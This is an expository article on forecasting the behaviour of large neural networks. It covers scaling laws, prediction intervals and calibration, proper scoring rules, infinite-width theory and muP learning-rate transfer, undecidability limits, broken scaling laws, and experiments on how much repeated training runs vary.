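# Predicting the behaviour of large neural networks: forecasts, ranges and calibrated uncertainty

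## What can be predicted about a large neural network, and in what form

Predicting the behaviour of a large neural network means stating in advance how its training will go or what the finished network will do. These forecasts vary in quality. Engineers can often use a series of small training runs to predict how well a much larger run will do at its training objective, but nobody can list beforehand the questions that a given language model will get wrong. When forecasters cannot make an exact prediction, they give ranges and probabilities. These also need checking, since a range can miss the actual result or be too wide to be useful.

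### Networks, training and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a piece of text or an image, into an output. It consists of many layers of simple operations, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Modern networks often have hundreds of billions of them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients that define such a system: the architecture (which operations, in which order), the data, an objective that measures how well the network does on the data, and a rule for changing the parameters.

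The objective is usually a loss, the average penalty for the network's predictions, so lower is better. Training starts from random parameters and reduces the loss by gradient descent. At each step a computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly (this is the gradient) and then moves all of them a little way downhill:

new θ = old θ − η × gradient

Here θ stands for the parameters, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, if a toy network has one parameter, currently 3, and a loss of (θ − 1)², the gradient is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameter moves to 2.6 and the loss falls from 4 to 2.56. A real run repeats this step many times on fresh batches of data. A single number, the seed, determines the run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. The total number of arithmetic operations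 in the run is its training compute, measured in FLOP.

A language model is a network that assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. It learns to do this in pretraining, the first stage, on up to trillions of tokens of text. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model answers and acts. Two common ones are further training to follow instructions and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences to train the model (Nguyen, 2026, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*).

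Most users care about a model's downstream performance, meaning its score on useful tasks, rather than the loss itself. Downstream performance is usually measured with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems with a fixed rule for marking them. Benchmarks are meant to represent the real world but sometimes do so badly. For example, Nguyen recalls image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach.

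### What there is to predict

A useful prediction about a neural network comes before the event, takes fewer resources than the event, or concerns something that the output does not show. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every parameter, gradient and loss value. Anyone who runs the same program with the same seed on the same equipment should also get the same output, so exact prediction is in a sense trivial. But repeating a training run that took months does not forecast it, and nobody can run a model that has not been built. Running a model on a question produces an answer but does not reveal whether the answer is right.

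There are six such things that people try to predict about large networks:

- The course and final loss of a training run. Companies want this before they commit the money, and the main tool is the scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or training compute.
- A model's score on a task. This depends on the loss, but not in any simple way.
- The next generation of models: what systems that do not exist yet will be able to do, and when.
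- The correctness of one answer. A doctor with a single question gets little comfort from a model's average.
- The outputs over a whole range of inputs, for example whether any change to an image below a certain size can flip its label. Here one exception is enough to refute the claim.
- The frequency of a rare behaviour, perhaps one that turns up once in a million conversations and never in testing.

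*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sorts predictions about AI systems by whether they concern a single case or a batch, a present or hypothetical system, and the near or distant future. It also separates forecasts made before the system runs from checks on existing outputs. The checks are easier but sometimes come too late.

Nguyen counts scaling laws among the few predictive tools in the field that extrapolate well, meaning they hold outside the range of the data they are based on. But researchers often cannot tell from existing theory when a network will remain reliable. In particular, they have no robust general test for distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained or checked on and the cases it now receives.

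### Why averages are easier than single cases

No forecaster can do better than 50% on a single toss of a fair coin. In 10,000 tosses, however, the number of heads will, with 95% probability, lie between about 4,900 and 5,100. The typical error in predicting the share of heads is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tosses, or 5 percentage points for 100 tosses and half a point for 10,000. The share becomes more predictable because heads and tails tend to balance out over many tosses, even though each toss is as unpredictable as before.

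A language model's loss behaves so regularly partly because it is an average over a great many tokens. Simon and colleagues compare this to a gas, whose pressure follows a simple law although nobody can track the molecules. They regard a theory that follows individual parameters in practical systems as "all but hopeless", and hope instead for a theory of coarse statistics.

Errors cancel only if they are largely independent. Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a bag of two, one that lands heads 40% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time. The first toss has a 50% chance of landing heads, but over 10,000 tosses the share of heads will almost certainly be close to 40% or 60% rather than 50%. The uncertainty about which coin was drawn affects every toss, so planning more tosses doesn't reduce it, but observing a few hundred is enough to identify the coin.

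Doubt about a coin's bias is epistemic uncertainty, which more data or knowledge would remove. Doubt about the next toss of a coin whose bias is known is aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the outcome itself. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no extra context or training data would let a language model improve on 50% when predicting the toss of a fair coin. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of epistemic uncertainty in which a model trained mostly on English faces a language with little available text. When a request has several equally good replies, the uncertainty is aleatoric.

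The division is less clean than in the coin example. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, call it too crude for language models, where variation can enter through the wording of the prompt, the parameters, the next-token probabilities, or the procedure that picks a token from them. Reuter and de Franca (2026), in *Are you sure?*, add that the two kinds of uncertainty are often hard to separate strictly in practice, since both depend on the available data and the model's assumptions. The division still seems worth keeping for judging whether collecting more data would help.

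Systems with the same average performance can also differ in how predictable their individual failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six hypothetical systems for driving cars, all with an average performance of 62.5%. For one of them, failure depends on how winding the road is, so a simple curve in that one variable forecasts it well. For two others, the forecast needs both how winding the road is and how foggy it is. For the last two, no simple formula using these variables is much use. A passenger would much prefer the first system, because it is clear which trips to avoid. The paper defines unpredictability relative to the forecaster, as the best expected score that any method from a given family can achieve within a given budget, so failures that look random to one method may be predictable with a better one.

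### Ranges and coverage

The simplest forecast is a point estimate, a single number such as "the final loss will be 2.00". It doesn't indicate how far off it might be. A range does, but people often confuse two kinds of range. A confidence interval is a range for an unknown fixed quantity, such as the average loss over all possible seeds, while a prediction interval is a range for one new observation, such as the loss of the next run.

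Suppose an engineer trains the same small model 16 times with different seeds and finds a mean loss of 2.00, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. If the losses follow a bell curve, the two 95% ranges are:

- confidence interval: 2.00 ± 2.13 × 0.02 × √(1/16), or 1.989 to 2.011
- prediction interval: 2.00 ± 2.13 × 0.02 × √(1 + 1/16), or 1.956 to 2.044

The 2.13 comes from the t distribution, which allows for the small number of runs. The extra 1 under the square root accounts for the scatter of the single new run, and the formulas that Reuter and de Franca give for fitted curves contain the same term. More runs would shrink the confidence interval towards zero, but the prediction interval would never get much narrower than ± 0.039. Anyone who offers the 95% confidence interval as a forecast of the next run will be right only about four times in ten.

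Coverage is the fraction of cases in which the true value falls inside the range. If a method's 90% ranges contain only 70 out of 100 outcomes, they are too narrow or the conditions have changed. Some methods, such as conformal prediction, can guarantee average coverage under stated assumptions.

Coverage alone, however, is too easy a test. A range from 0 to 100% covers every possible accuracy score. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) give a less extreme example in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In each of 10,000 simulated rounds, they drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew μ. Another knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes, so it issued the same forecast every time. Their 90% prediction intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7%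 of the outcomes respectively, so both passed the coverage test, but the first forecaster's intervals were narrower, with an average width of 3.29 compared with 4.65.

Some users only need to know whether the outcome will be above or below zero. The informed forecaster's range lies wholly on one side of zero in about one round in ten. The other range runs from −2.33 to 2.33 in every round, so it always includes zero. With 50% ranges, the informed forecaster's range lies on one side of zero in half the rounds, while the other range still always includes zero. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should aim for the narrowest forecasts that remain calibrated.

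### Scoring stated probabilities

The forecast for a yes-or-no event, such as whether a model's answer is right, is a probability. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. They discriminate well if right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones, whatever the exact values. A forecaster can have either property without the other. One who always gives the long-run average is calibrated but does not discriminate. Giving 55% to every right answer and 45% to every wrong one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Metrics such as the expected calibration error can measure calibration separately, but a good overall score has to reflect both properties.

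The best-known score for probability forecasts, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) was concerned about forecasters who stated probabilities they didn't believe in order to score better. The usual version for yes-or-no events is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all forecasts. It runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version added the errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

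Suppose two forecasters hold the same beliefs about whether a language model will answer each of five questions correctly. Forecaster A reports the probabilities it believes, while forecaster B likes to sound decisive and pushes every probability to 0.99 or 0.01.

| Question | Model right? | A states | A's penalty | B states | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
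| 2 | yes | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | no | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.9801 |
| 4 | yes | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | no | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score | | | 0.108 | | 0.196 |

Both forecasters gave the correct answer a probability above one half on four of the five questions, so they tie on the number of hits. The Brier score favours A, and the log score favours A more strongly, at 0.36 against 0.93 for B. If B had given a probability of 1.00 on the third question, B's log score would have been infinite.

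Five events could easily have gone the other way. If the model had got question 3 right, B would have won comfortably. The argument for honesty concerns the expected score. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p, the expected Brier penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected penalty of 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.30 for stating 1.0. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if stating one's true belief is the only way to get the best expected score. The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper. Such scores had applications in meteorology, economics and psychology by the 1970s (*Proper scoring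 rules for estimation*, 2025).

Some plausible alternative scoring rules don't encourage forecasters to report the probabilities they believe. One rule scores forecasters by the probability they gave to whatever happened. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 then expects a score of 0.58 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 1, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Counting correct predictions is not much better, because forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score.

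The leftover term q(1 − q) also means that a score can't be interpreted by itself. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, for which even the best possible forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a log score of about 0.61. Those scores would be poor on easier events. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only on the same set of cases. It also helps to include a simple reference forecast. Brier compared ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 on the original scale, with a constant forecast of 30%, which scored 0.42.

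The choice between the two scores is partly a matter of preference. The log score sets no limit on the penalty for a confident error, so one bad forecast can dominate the average over a long record, and Gneiting and colleagues count this lack of robustness against it. The pretraining loss of a language model is the log score for the next token, so pretraining pushes the model's token probabilities towards the true frequencies in its training text. This does not guarantee that the model's confidence in a whole answer is reliable, especially after post-training.

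## What theory predicts about training, and where it stops

Theory gives its most exact predictions for infinitely wide networks. The width of a layer is the number of units in it, each computing one number and passing it on. As a layer gets wider, the randomness of single units averages out, as it does over many coin tosses, and in the limit some training runs have an exact solution. No real network is infinitely wide, so these solutions are useful only to the extent that they approximate large finite networks.

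### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out the best-known case. When gradient descent changes the parameters to reduce the error on one training example, the outputs for other examples move too. The neural tangent kernel, K, measures by how much. For two inputs x and x′,

K(x, x′) = sum over all parameters p of (∂f(x)/∂p) × (∂f(x′)/∂p)

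Here f(x) is the network's output for input x, and ∂f(x)/∂p is the rate at which that output changes with the parameter p. The kernel is large when changing the same parameters shifts the outputs for both inputs in the same direction.

Suppose the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, (f − y)², where y is the target. Gradient descent then moves each parameter at a rate equal to minus the sum, over the training examples, of the error times ∂f/∂p. Multiplying that rate by ∂f(x)/∂p and adding up over the parameters gives the speed at which f(x) itself changes. The products of derivatives are just the entries of K, so with f and y as lists over all the training examples,

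df/dt = −K(f − y)

Training time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, provided the steps are small.

This equation doesn't help much with an ordinary network, because K changes along with the parameters. But Jacot and colleagues proved that, with suitable scaling, K approaches a matrix that doesn't depend on the random starting parameters and stays constant during training as the width grows. The equation then has a simple solution. Each eigenvector of K is a pattern of errors across the examples that keeps its shape as it shrinks. If its eigenvalue is λ, a fraction e^(−λt) of it remains at time t.

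For example, suppose two training images are very similar, with K equal to 0.505 for each image with itself and 0.495 between them. One eigenvector represents equal errors on the two images and has eigenvalue 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. The other represents equal but opposite errors and has eigenvalue 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01. At t = 5, about 0.7% of the shared error remains, compared with 95% of the opposite error. The network's average output is then nearly right, but it can hardly tell the images apart until about t = 500. If the error began at 1 on the first image and 0 on the second, the errors at t = 5 would be 0.48 and −0.47. The formula therefore predicts, before training begins, that the correct output for the second image will temporarily become wrong.

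Jacot and colleagues tested the theory on 512 images of handwritten digits. The kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078, so the errors along the three corresponding patterns should halve in about 15, 640 and 890 units of training time. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the network's starting output by exactly the second pattern. Wider networks followed the predicted curve more closely. Narrow networks learned faster than predicted, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

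The theory also predicts the range of outputs across random seeds. In the infinite-width limit, the outputs follow a bell curve before and throughout training, with a mean and variance that can be calculated. By the end of training, the spread has vanished on the training examples, but some remains on other inputs. Jacot and colleagues compared this forecast with ten networks at each of two widths, 50 and 1,000, all trained on four data points. The means and variances were close to the predicted ones even at width 50.

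In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) explained the result by showing that each parameter in a very wide network moves so little that the output is effectively a straight-line function of the movements, even though together they change the output a lot. They found close agreement between real networks and their straight-line versions for several architectures, including a wide network for classifying images. Their formulas also cover training in separate steps, where the fraction of an error that remains after s steps is (1 − ηλ)^s. With a learning rate η of 0.1, 50 steps leave 0.5% and 95% of the two errors in the example above. If η exceeds 2/λ for the largest eigenvalue, the error grows.

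### Learning features

In the kernel limit, a network's features, which are the values that reach its last layer, stay essentially as they were at the random start. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, call this a fatal weakness in a theory of practical networks, since the point of pretraining is to learn features that are useful for other tasks. They illustrated it with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network uses to represent words. The embeddings of American cities and states were essentially random in the kernel limit, but the cities separated from the states in a different infinite-width limit that allows features to change.

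How a network's starting parameters and learning rate scale with width determines which limit it approaches. Yang and Hu studied a broad family of scaling rules, excluding those that make the outputs grow without bound or never change. They proved that each remaining rule leads to either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, but not both. On their two test tasks, the feature-learning limit outperformed both the kernel limit and finite networks, which came closer to it as they got wider.

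*Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) disputes that the missing features explain the kernel's poor results. It points out that an infinitely wide random network already contains an unlimited variety of features for the last layer to use, and it presents a kernel limit, based on a different training rule, that closes the performance gap with finite networks. Even if this is right, a kernel can match a finite network's score without predicting how that network reaches it.

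With feature learning, the infinite-width limit is still deterministic. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) describes the limit with equations that don't depend on the starting weights, so two infinitely wide networks with different seeds would learn the same function. But the kernel changes during training, so the simple formula e^(−λt) no longer applies.

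### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

In practice, the feature-learning limit helps engineers choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that training doesn't adjust. Engineers can try dozens of values on a small model but not on one that costs millions of dollars to train. But the best value often depends on the model's size. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best learning rate for a simple image classifier changed by roughly a factor of ten as the width rose from 256 to 8,192.

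The same paper explains the remedy with a sum of n independent random numbers, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the sum must be multiplied by a constant c to give it a standard deviation of 2. For n = 100 the right constant is 0.2, but using 0.2 for n = 10,000 gives a standard deviation of 20. The remedy is to write c as α/√n and tune α instead. The best α is 2 for every n, so it can be found on a small problem and copied to a large one.

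The maximal update parametrization (muP), which Yang and Hu proposed, scales the starting weights and learning rates so that every layer's features change by an amount that doesn't depend on width. With Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, the learning rate for the hidden layers has to be inversely proportional to width. If 0.004 works best at width 256, the rule gives 0.004/32 = 0.000125 at width 8,192. Other layers have different rules. The output weights, for example, start with a variance proportional to 1/width² rather than the usual 1/width.

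*Tensor Programs V* used this method to tune a model of 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one of 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as pretraining. Some settings don't transfer, especially those meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The paper tests transfer across depth, batch size and training time in experiments but gives no theoretical justification for it. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) recounts how later researchers extended muP to more architectures and optimizers.

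*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gave the first proof that the learning rate transfers. It covers networks with any number of layers but no nonlinear operations, trained by plain gradient descent. Under μP, the best learning rate approaches a constant above zero as the width grows. For the first training step, Hayou also shows that the gap between the best learning rate and this constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/√width, so a hundredfold increase in width cuts the bound on the gap by a factor of ten. Under the standard scaling, the best learning rate falls towards zero, so a value tuned on a small model becomes too large as the width grows.

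It is less clear whether muP works in real language models for the reasons its inventors gave. At the start of training, a layer's weights are random and unrelated to its inputs. The updates are computed from those inputs and so align with them, which gives the updates a disproportionate effect that grows with the square root of the width. muP compensates by making updates smaller in wide networks. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) measured this alignment while training language models and found that the disproportionate effect disappeared early on. For most of the run, weight decay kept the effect of updates similar across widths, but only if its strength per step didn't fall along with the learning rate. In standard weight decay it does fall, and learning rates transferred poorly. Kosson and colleagues could largely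 replace muP with a more gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training.

*How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites research that found muP helps mainly early in training and that longer runs need changes to weight decay. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) nevertheless calls muP a notable achievement of deep learning theory. That seems fair, but the recipe is currently better supported than the explanation of why it works. Engineers can test it by varying the learning rate at several small widths. If the best value drifts steadily with width, it will probably be wrong at the target size.

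### Convergence in deep residual networks

Much of this theory lets the width grow while the number of layers stays fixed, whereas large models are also deep. Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026), in *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved a result for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the values it receives. Most language models have this structure. Let L be the number of layers, M the width inside each layer and D the length of the list of numbers passed between layers. After a fixed number of training steps, the gap between the network and its infinite limit is, with high probability, at most a constant times

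1/L + √(D/(LM)) + 1/√D

Adding layers alone can't bring a network to the limit, because extra layers don't reduce the last term of the bound. For a network with P parameters in the best proportions, the bound shrinks as P^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many parameters. In experiments, the internal values converged at about this rate. The outputs converged slightly faster, and Chaintron and colleagues conjecture a rate of P^(−1/5) for them. At that rate, halving the output error would take 32 times as many parameters.

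The theorem shows that a well-defined limit exists and which shapes of network approach it, but it doesn't predict the final loss of a commercial training run. It requires a modified form of gradient descent that clips certain quantities, and the constant in the bound grows faster than exponentially with the number of steps and training examples. The experiments used 15 steps and ten examples. For a language model trained on trillions of tokens, the bound would be far too loose to use.

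### Questions that no algorithm can settle

Better mathematics might remove some of those restrictions, but other limits are permanent. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do.

No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print "yes". Given any program Q, we can write a new one that runs Q silently and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when Q finishes, so an algorithm that could decide whether programs print "yes" could also decide whether Q finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

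The undecidability argument doesn't apply to a single pass through a language model. A pass always stops after a fixed number of operations, and a model with a maximum input length accepts only finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. In practice this would take far too much computation, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens. Verifying a network remains computationally hard even with cleverer methods.

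Rice's theorem applies to systems that can write and run arbitrary programs with unlimited time and memory. No checker can correctly decide, for every such system, whether it will ever send a particular message. Someone might still prove that one particular system never will, and a checker that sometimes answers "don't know" could be right whenever it gives a definite answer. The question becomes decidable with a time limit, such as an hour, because an engineer can run the system for that long and see whether it sends the message.

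The theorem also doesn't rule out estimating averages. An engineer can run a system on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and estimate the share it finishes in under an hour to within about 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Similarly, for prediction ranges, useful guarantees of average coverage are possible, but guarantees for every single input are not, at least without further assumptions.

### Processes that may have no shortcut

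Even a question with a definite answer may take a long time to settle. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no faster way to find out what they will do than to run them. His best-known example, Rule 30, repeatedly recolours a row of black and white cells. At each step, if a cell and its right neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left neighbour's colour. Otherwise, it takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour. When the row starts with a single black cell, the colours that cell takes over time look random, and Wolfram conjectured that there is no quick way to work out the later ones.

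Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems can be solved within a given number of steps but not in far fewer. However, they constructed such problems specially for the proof, which doesn't establish that training a neural network is one of them.

Tiny differences between training runs can grow, so the exact final value of every parameter may well be irreducible, meaning that the only way to find it is to carry out the run. Other aspects of training can be forecast without a run. In the kernel limit, Lee and colleagues can calculate the outputs at any time directly from the starting network, because the formula depends on time through terms like e^(−λt), which are no harder to work out for t = 5,000,000 than for t = 5. However, the kernel has an entry for every pair of training examples, so a million examples require a trillion entries.

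Forecasters also rarely need the complete state of a process. In long runs of Rule 30, about half the cells in the middle column are black. Irreducibility therefore seems a weak objection to forecasting a model's average loss, but a stronger one to forecasting its exact words in a long conversation.

### Changes of regime

Forecasters who extrapolate from past runs, rather than deriving the result, face a different problem. The simplest scaling law is a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Real curves sometimes bend. In 2023 Ethan Caballero and coauthors proposed the broken neural scaling law, a formula that joins several straight segments smoothly. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, build on it. With one break, and leaving out the floor below which the error can't fall, it amounts to

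y = b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(c₁/f))^(−f)

Here y is the error and x is a quantity such as the amount of data. On logarithmic axes, the slope is −c₀ well before the break at d and −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. A smaller f makes the bend sharper.

Suppose that b = 1, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.4 and f = 0.1, and that the largest run so far had x = 100,000. The following curves differ only in whether and where they break:

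| Curve | Error at x = 100,000 | Error at x = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| No break | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| Break at 10 million | 0.316 | 0.063 |
| Break at 1 million | 0.316 | 0.025 |

At x = 100,000, the curves agree to within about one part in 100,000. Repeated runs can easily vary by 1%, so these data can't distinguish them. A forecaster who considers all three curves plausible needs a range at least as wide as 0.025 to 0.158. One who gives a narrow range around 0.158 is assuming that no break will occur, and a standard confidence interval for the fitted line does not account for the risk that this assumption is wrong.

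*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* extends the formula to several inputs at once, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. It can also represent curves that turn back up, for example when the learning rate is too high. Caballero and colleagues compared the new formula with earlier ones and with simplified versions of it, scoring each on data they had left out of the fit. The full formula extrapolated best on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. In the language test that varied model size, tokens processed and dataset size together, its typical error was about 0.8%, compared with about 6% for an earlier formula.

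With enough breaks, the new formula and the simplified versions can all approximate any continuous curve, so flexibility doesn't explain why their forecasts differ. A close fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence about future ones, and the forecast depends on the assumptions about the curve's shape built into the formula. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues hold back some of the larger runs, fit the formula to the rest and see which number best predicts the held-back runs.

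Caballero and colleagues' hardest example is sparse parity. The input is a string of 40 bits, and the network must work out whether the number of ones at 4 secret positions is odd or even. There are 91,390 possible sets of positions, and a network that knows only three of the four is no more accurate than one that guesses. For the first few hundred training steps, neither the loss nor the error visibly improves. Then the network starts to succeed, a pattern similar to the "emergent" abilities of some larger language models. Caballero and colleagues averaged each data point over more than 100 random seeds, and their formula extrapolated the results accurately despite the flat start.

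They also tested the case without noise, as if they had averaged over infinitely many seeds. They generated exact points from the fitted formula and tried to recover the formula from some of them. Even then, the forecast was accurate beyond a break only if the points used for fitting came close enough to the break. This test makes forecasting easier because it assumes that the formula is correct. In practice, measurements are noisy and the true curve may have another shape.

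A smooth curve contains faint traces of a later bend, like the one part in 100,000 in the example above, so the obstacle is not absolute. The result also does not imply that a break is likely in any particular case, and many curves continue much as before. A forecaster may have reasons beyond the curve itself to expect a change. Someone who knows how sparse parity works, for instance, would expect a sudden improvement even after seeing only the flat part.

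### How much this theory covers

Nguyen describes the predictive reach of theory as "narrowly circumscribed" in practice. Networks are extremely complicated functions, and real data rarely satisfy the assumptions that proofs require. Besides scaling laws, Nguyen's main exception is infinite-width theory, which has predicted how the best learning rate changes with model size. Measurements by Kosson and colleagues suggest that this success is partly due to weight decay, which the original theory did not cover.

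Nguyen also contrasts deep learning with physics, where the same law of gravity applies to objects on Earth and to the Moon. Most regularities in deep learning hold only in settings close to the ones where researchers found them. Many hyperparameters still have no such rule, so practitioners choose them through extensive search, manual tuning and intuition.

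## Measuring how much repeated runs differ

As in the earlier example of 16 small runs, a forecast of a single training run can't reliably be more precise than the scatter between supposedly identical runs. So the first step is to repeat a run and measure how much the results vary. Changing the whole seed gives the total scatter, which is usually what a forecaster needs, while changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data isolates one source of it.

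Fixing the seed doesn't always make two runs identical. Some operations on graphics processors (GPUs) add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites earlier research in which such implementation details caused about as much variance between trained networks as changing the seed did.

### How early differences grow

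Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how far a tiny change can send training off course. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Train a network up to some chosen moment.
2. Copy it and slightly disturb the copy's weights, either with random noise or in the direction of one extra training step.
3. Finish training both networks on the same data in the same order, with no other randomness.
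4. Compare the two finished networks.

They compared the networks in four ways. The simplest was the distance between the two lists of weights. The second was the loss barrier, which is the most the loss rises above a straight line between the two networks' losses as their weights are mixed in different proportions. For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.1 and an equal mix of them has a loss of 1.6, the barrier is at least 1.5. The third was the barrier after reordering the units of one network to match the other, since two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. The last compared the values inside the networks on the same inputs.

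For a small image classifier, disturbing the weights by 0.01% of their starting scale at the very start of training was enough to create a large barrier, and so was changing a single weight. The same disturbances had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and by the halfway point only disturbances of about 10% of the starting scale produced any barrier. Reordering the units didn't lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks had learned different functions, although a better matching method might have found an overlap.

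The differences did not grow exponentially, unlike those in standard models of chaos. Increasing the learning rate more slowly at first made training more stable, as did using a wide, shallow network, which is closer to the infinite-width limit, but neither removed the early sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues also found that pretrained networks were far more stable than randomly initialised ones when trained further on a new task. For some language models, however, longer pretraining made this later training less stable.

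### Equal scores, different answers

Two training runs can produce different networks with the same loss and accuracy. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 steps. At several points they copied the model, applied a disturbance of nominal size 10⁻⁵ to the copy, and trained both versions on the same data. A disturbance at step 2,000 changed 28 of 200 answers on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but accuracy stayed at 56.0%. A disturbance at step 4,000 changed no answers.

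PIQA questions have two options, so every changed answer turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Accuracy stayed the same, so 14 answers must have changed in each direction. If each change had been equally likely to help or hurt, the number of correct answers would typically have changed by about √28, or 5 questions (2.6 percentage points), so the exact tie was partly luck.

On a larger set of text, the disturbance at step 2,000 changed 35.7% of the model's top choices for the next token after only 200 more steps, while the average loss barely moved. Liu and colleagues attribute this to near-ties, where two tokens have almost equal probabilities and a tiny change can swap their order without much effect on the loss. In a longer text, one swap also changes the context for every later token, and only 0.8% of the generated texts remained identical.

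The timing of the sensitive period varied between seeds. Liu and colleagues designed a score to find it, but the learning rate better predicted how far the copies' updates would separate. Across ten points in one run, the learning rate had a correlation of 0.98 with that separation, compared with 0.64 for the score. A simple explanation is that larger steps pull the copies apart faster. When Liu and colleagues damped the training updates at the sensitive points, the share of top choices that changed fell from 35.7% to 0.83%, but the final loss rose by 0.11.

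The effect was much weaker in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After 1,000 further steps, about 2.3% of its top choices had changed, and its accuracy had changed by less than 0.75 points on average. That model had already finished a long pretraining run, so its size may not be the reason. These experiments understate how much ordinary runs differ, because both copies were trained on the same data. In the small model, changing the order of the data produced loss differences of about 0.5, compared with at most 0.06 for the disturbances.

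Individual weights are hard to forecast even within one run. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) used saved copies of image classifiers and of language models with up to 410 million parameters to test whether the last five recorded changes in the weights could predict the next five. For the language models, each recorded change covered 1,000 training steps. The large weight matrices were mostly unpredictable as a whole, but they contained small predictable groups whose membership changed over time. Biases and normalization parameters, which shift or rescale values inside the network, changed in simpler ways. These findings may help methods that speed up training by skipping steps, but they probably won't make it possible to forecast a model weight by weight.

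### When some runs fail

In some settings, a few runs fail completely while the others train normally. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted random tokens into the training text of models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters. They ran each setting with 20 seeds and counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps in a row. In one example, four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise differed only in their seeds, and two diverged.

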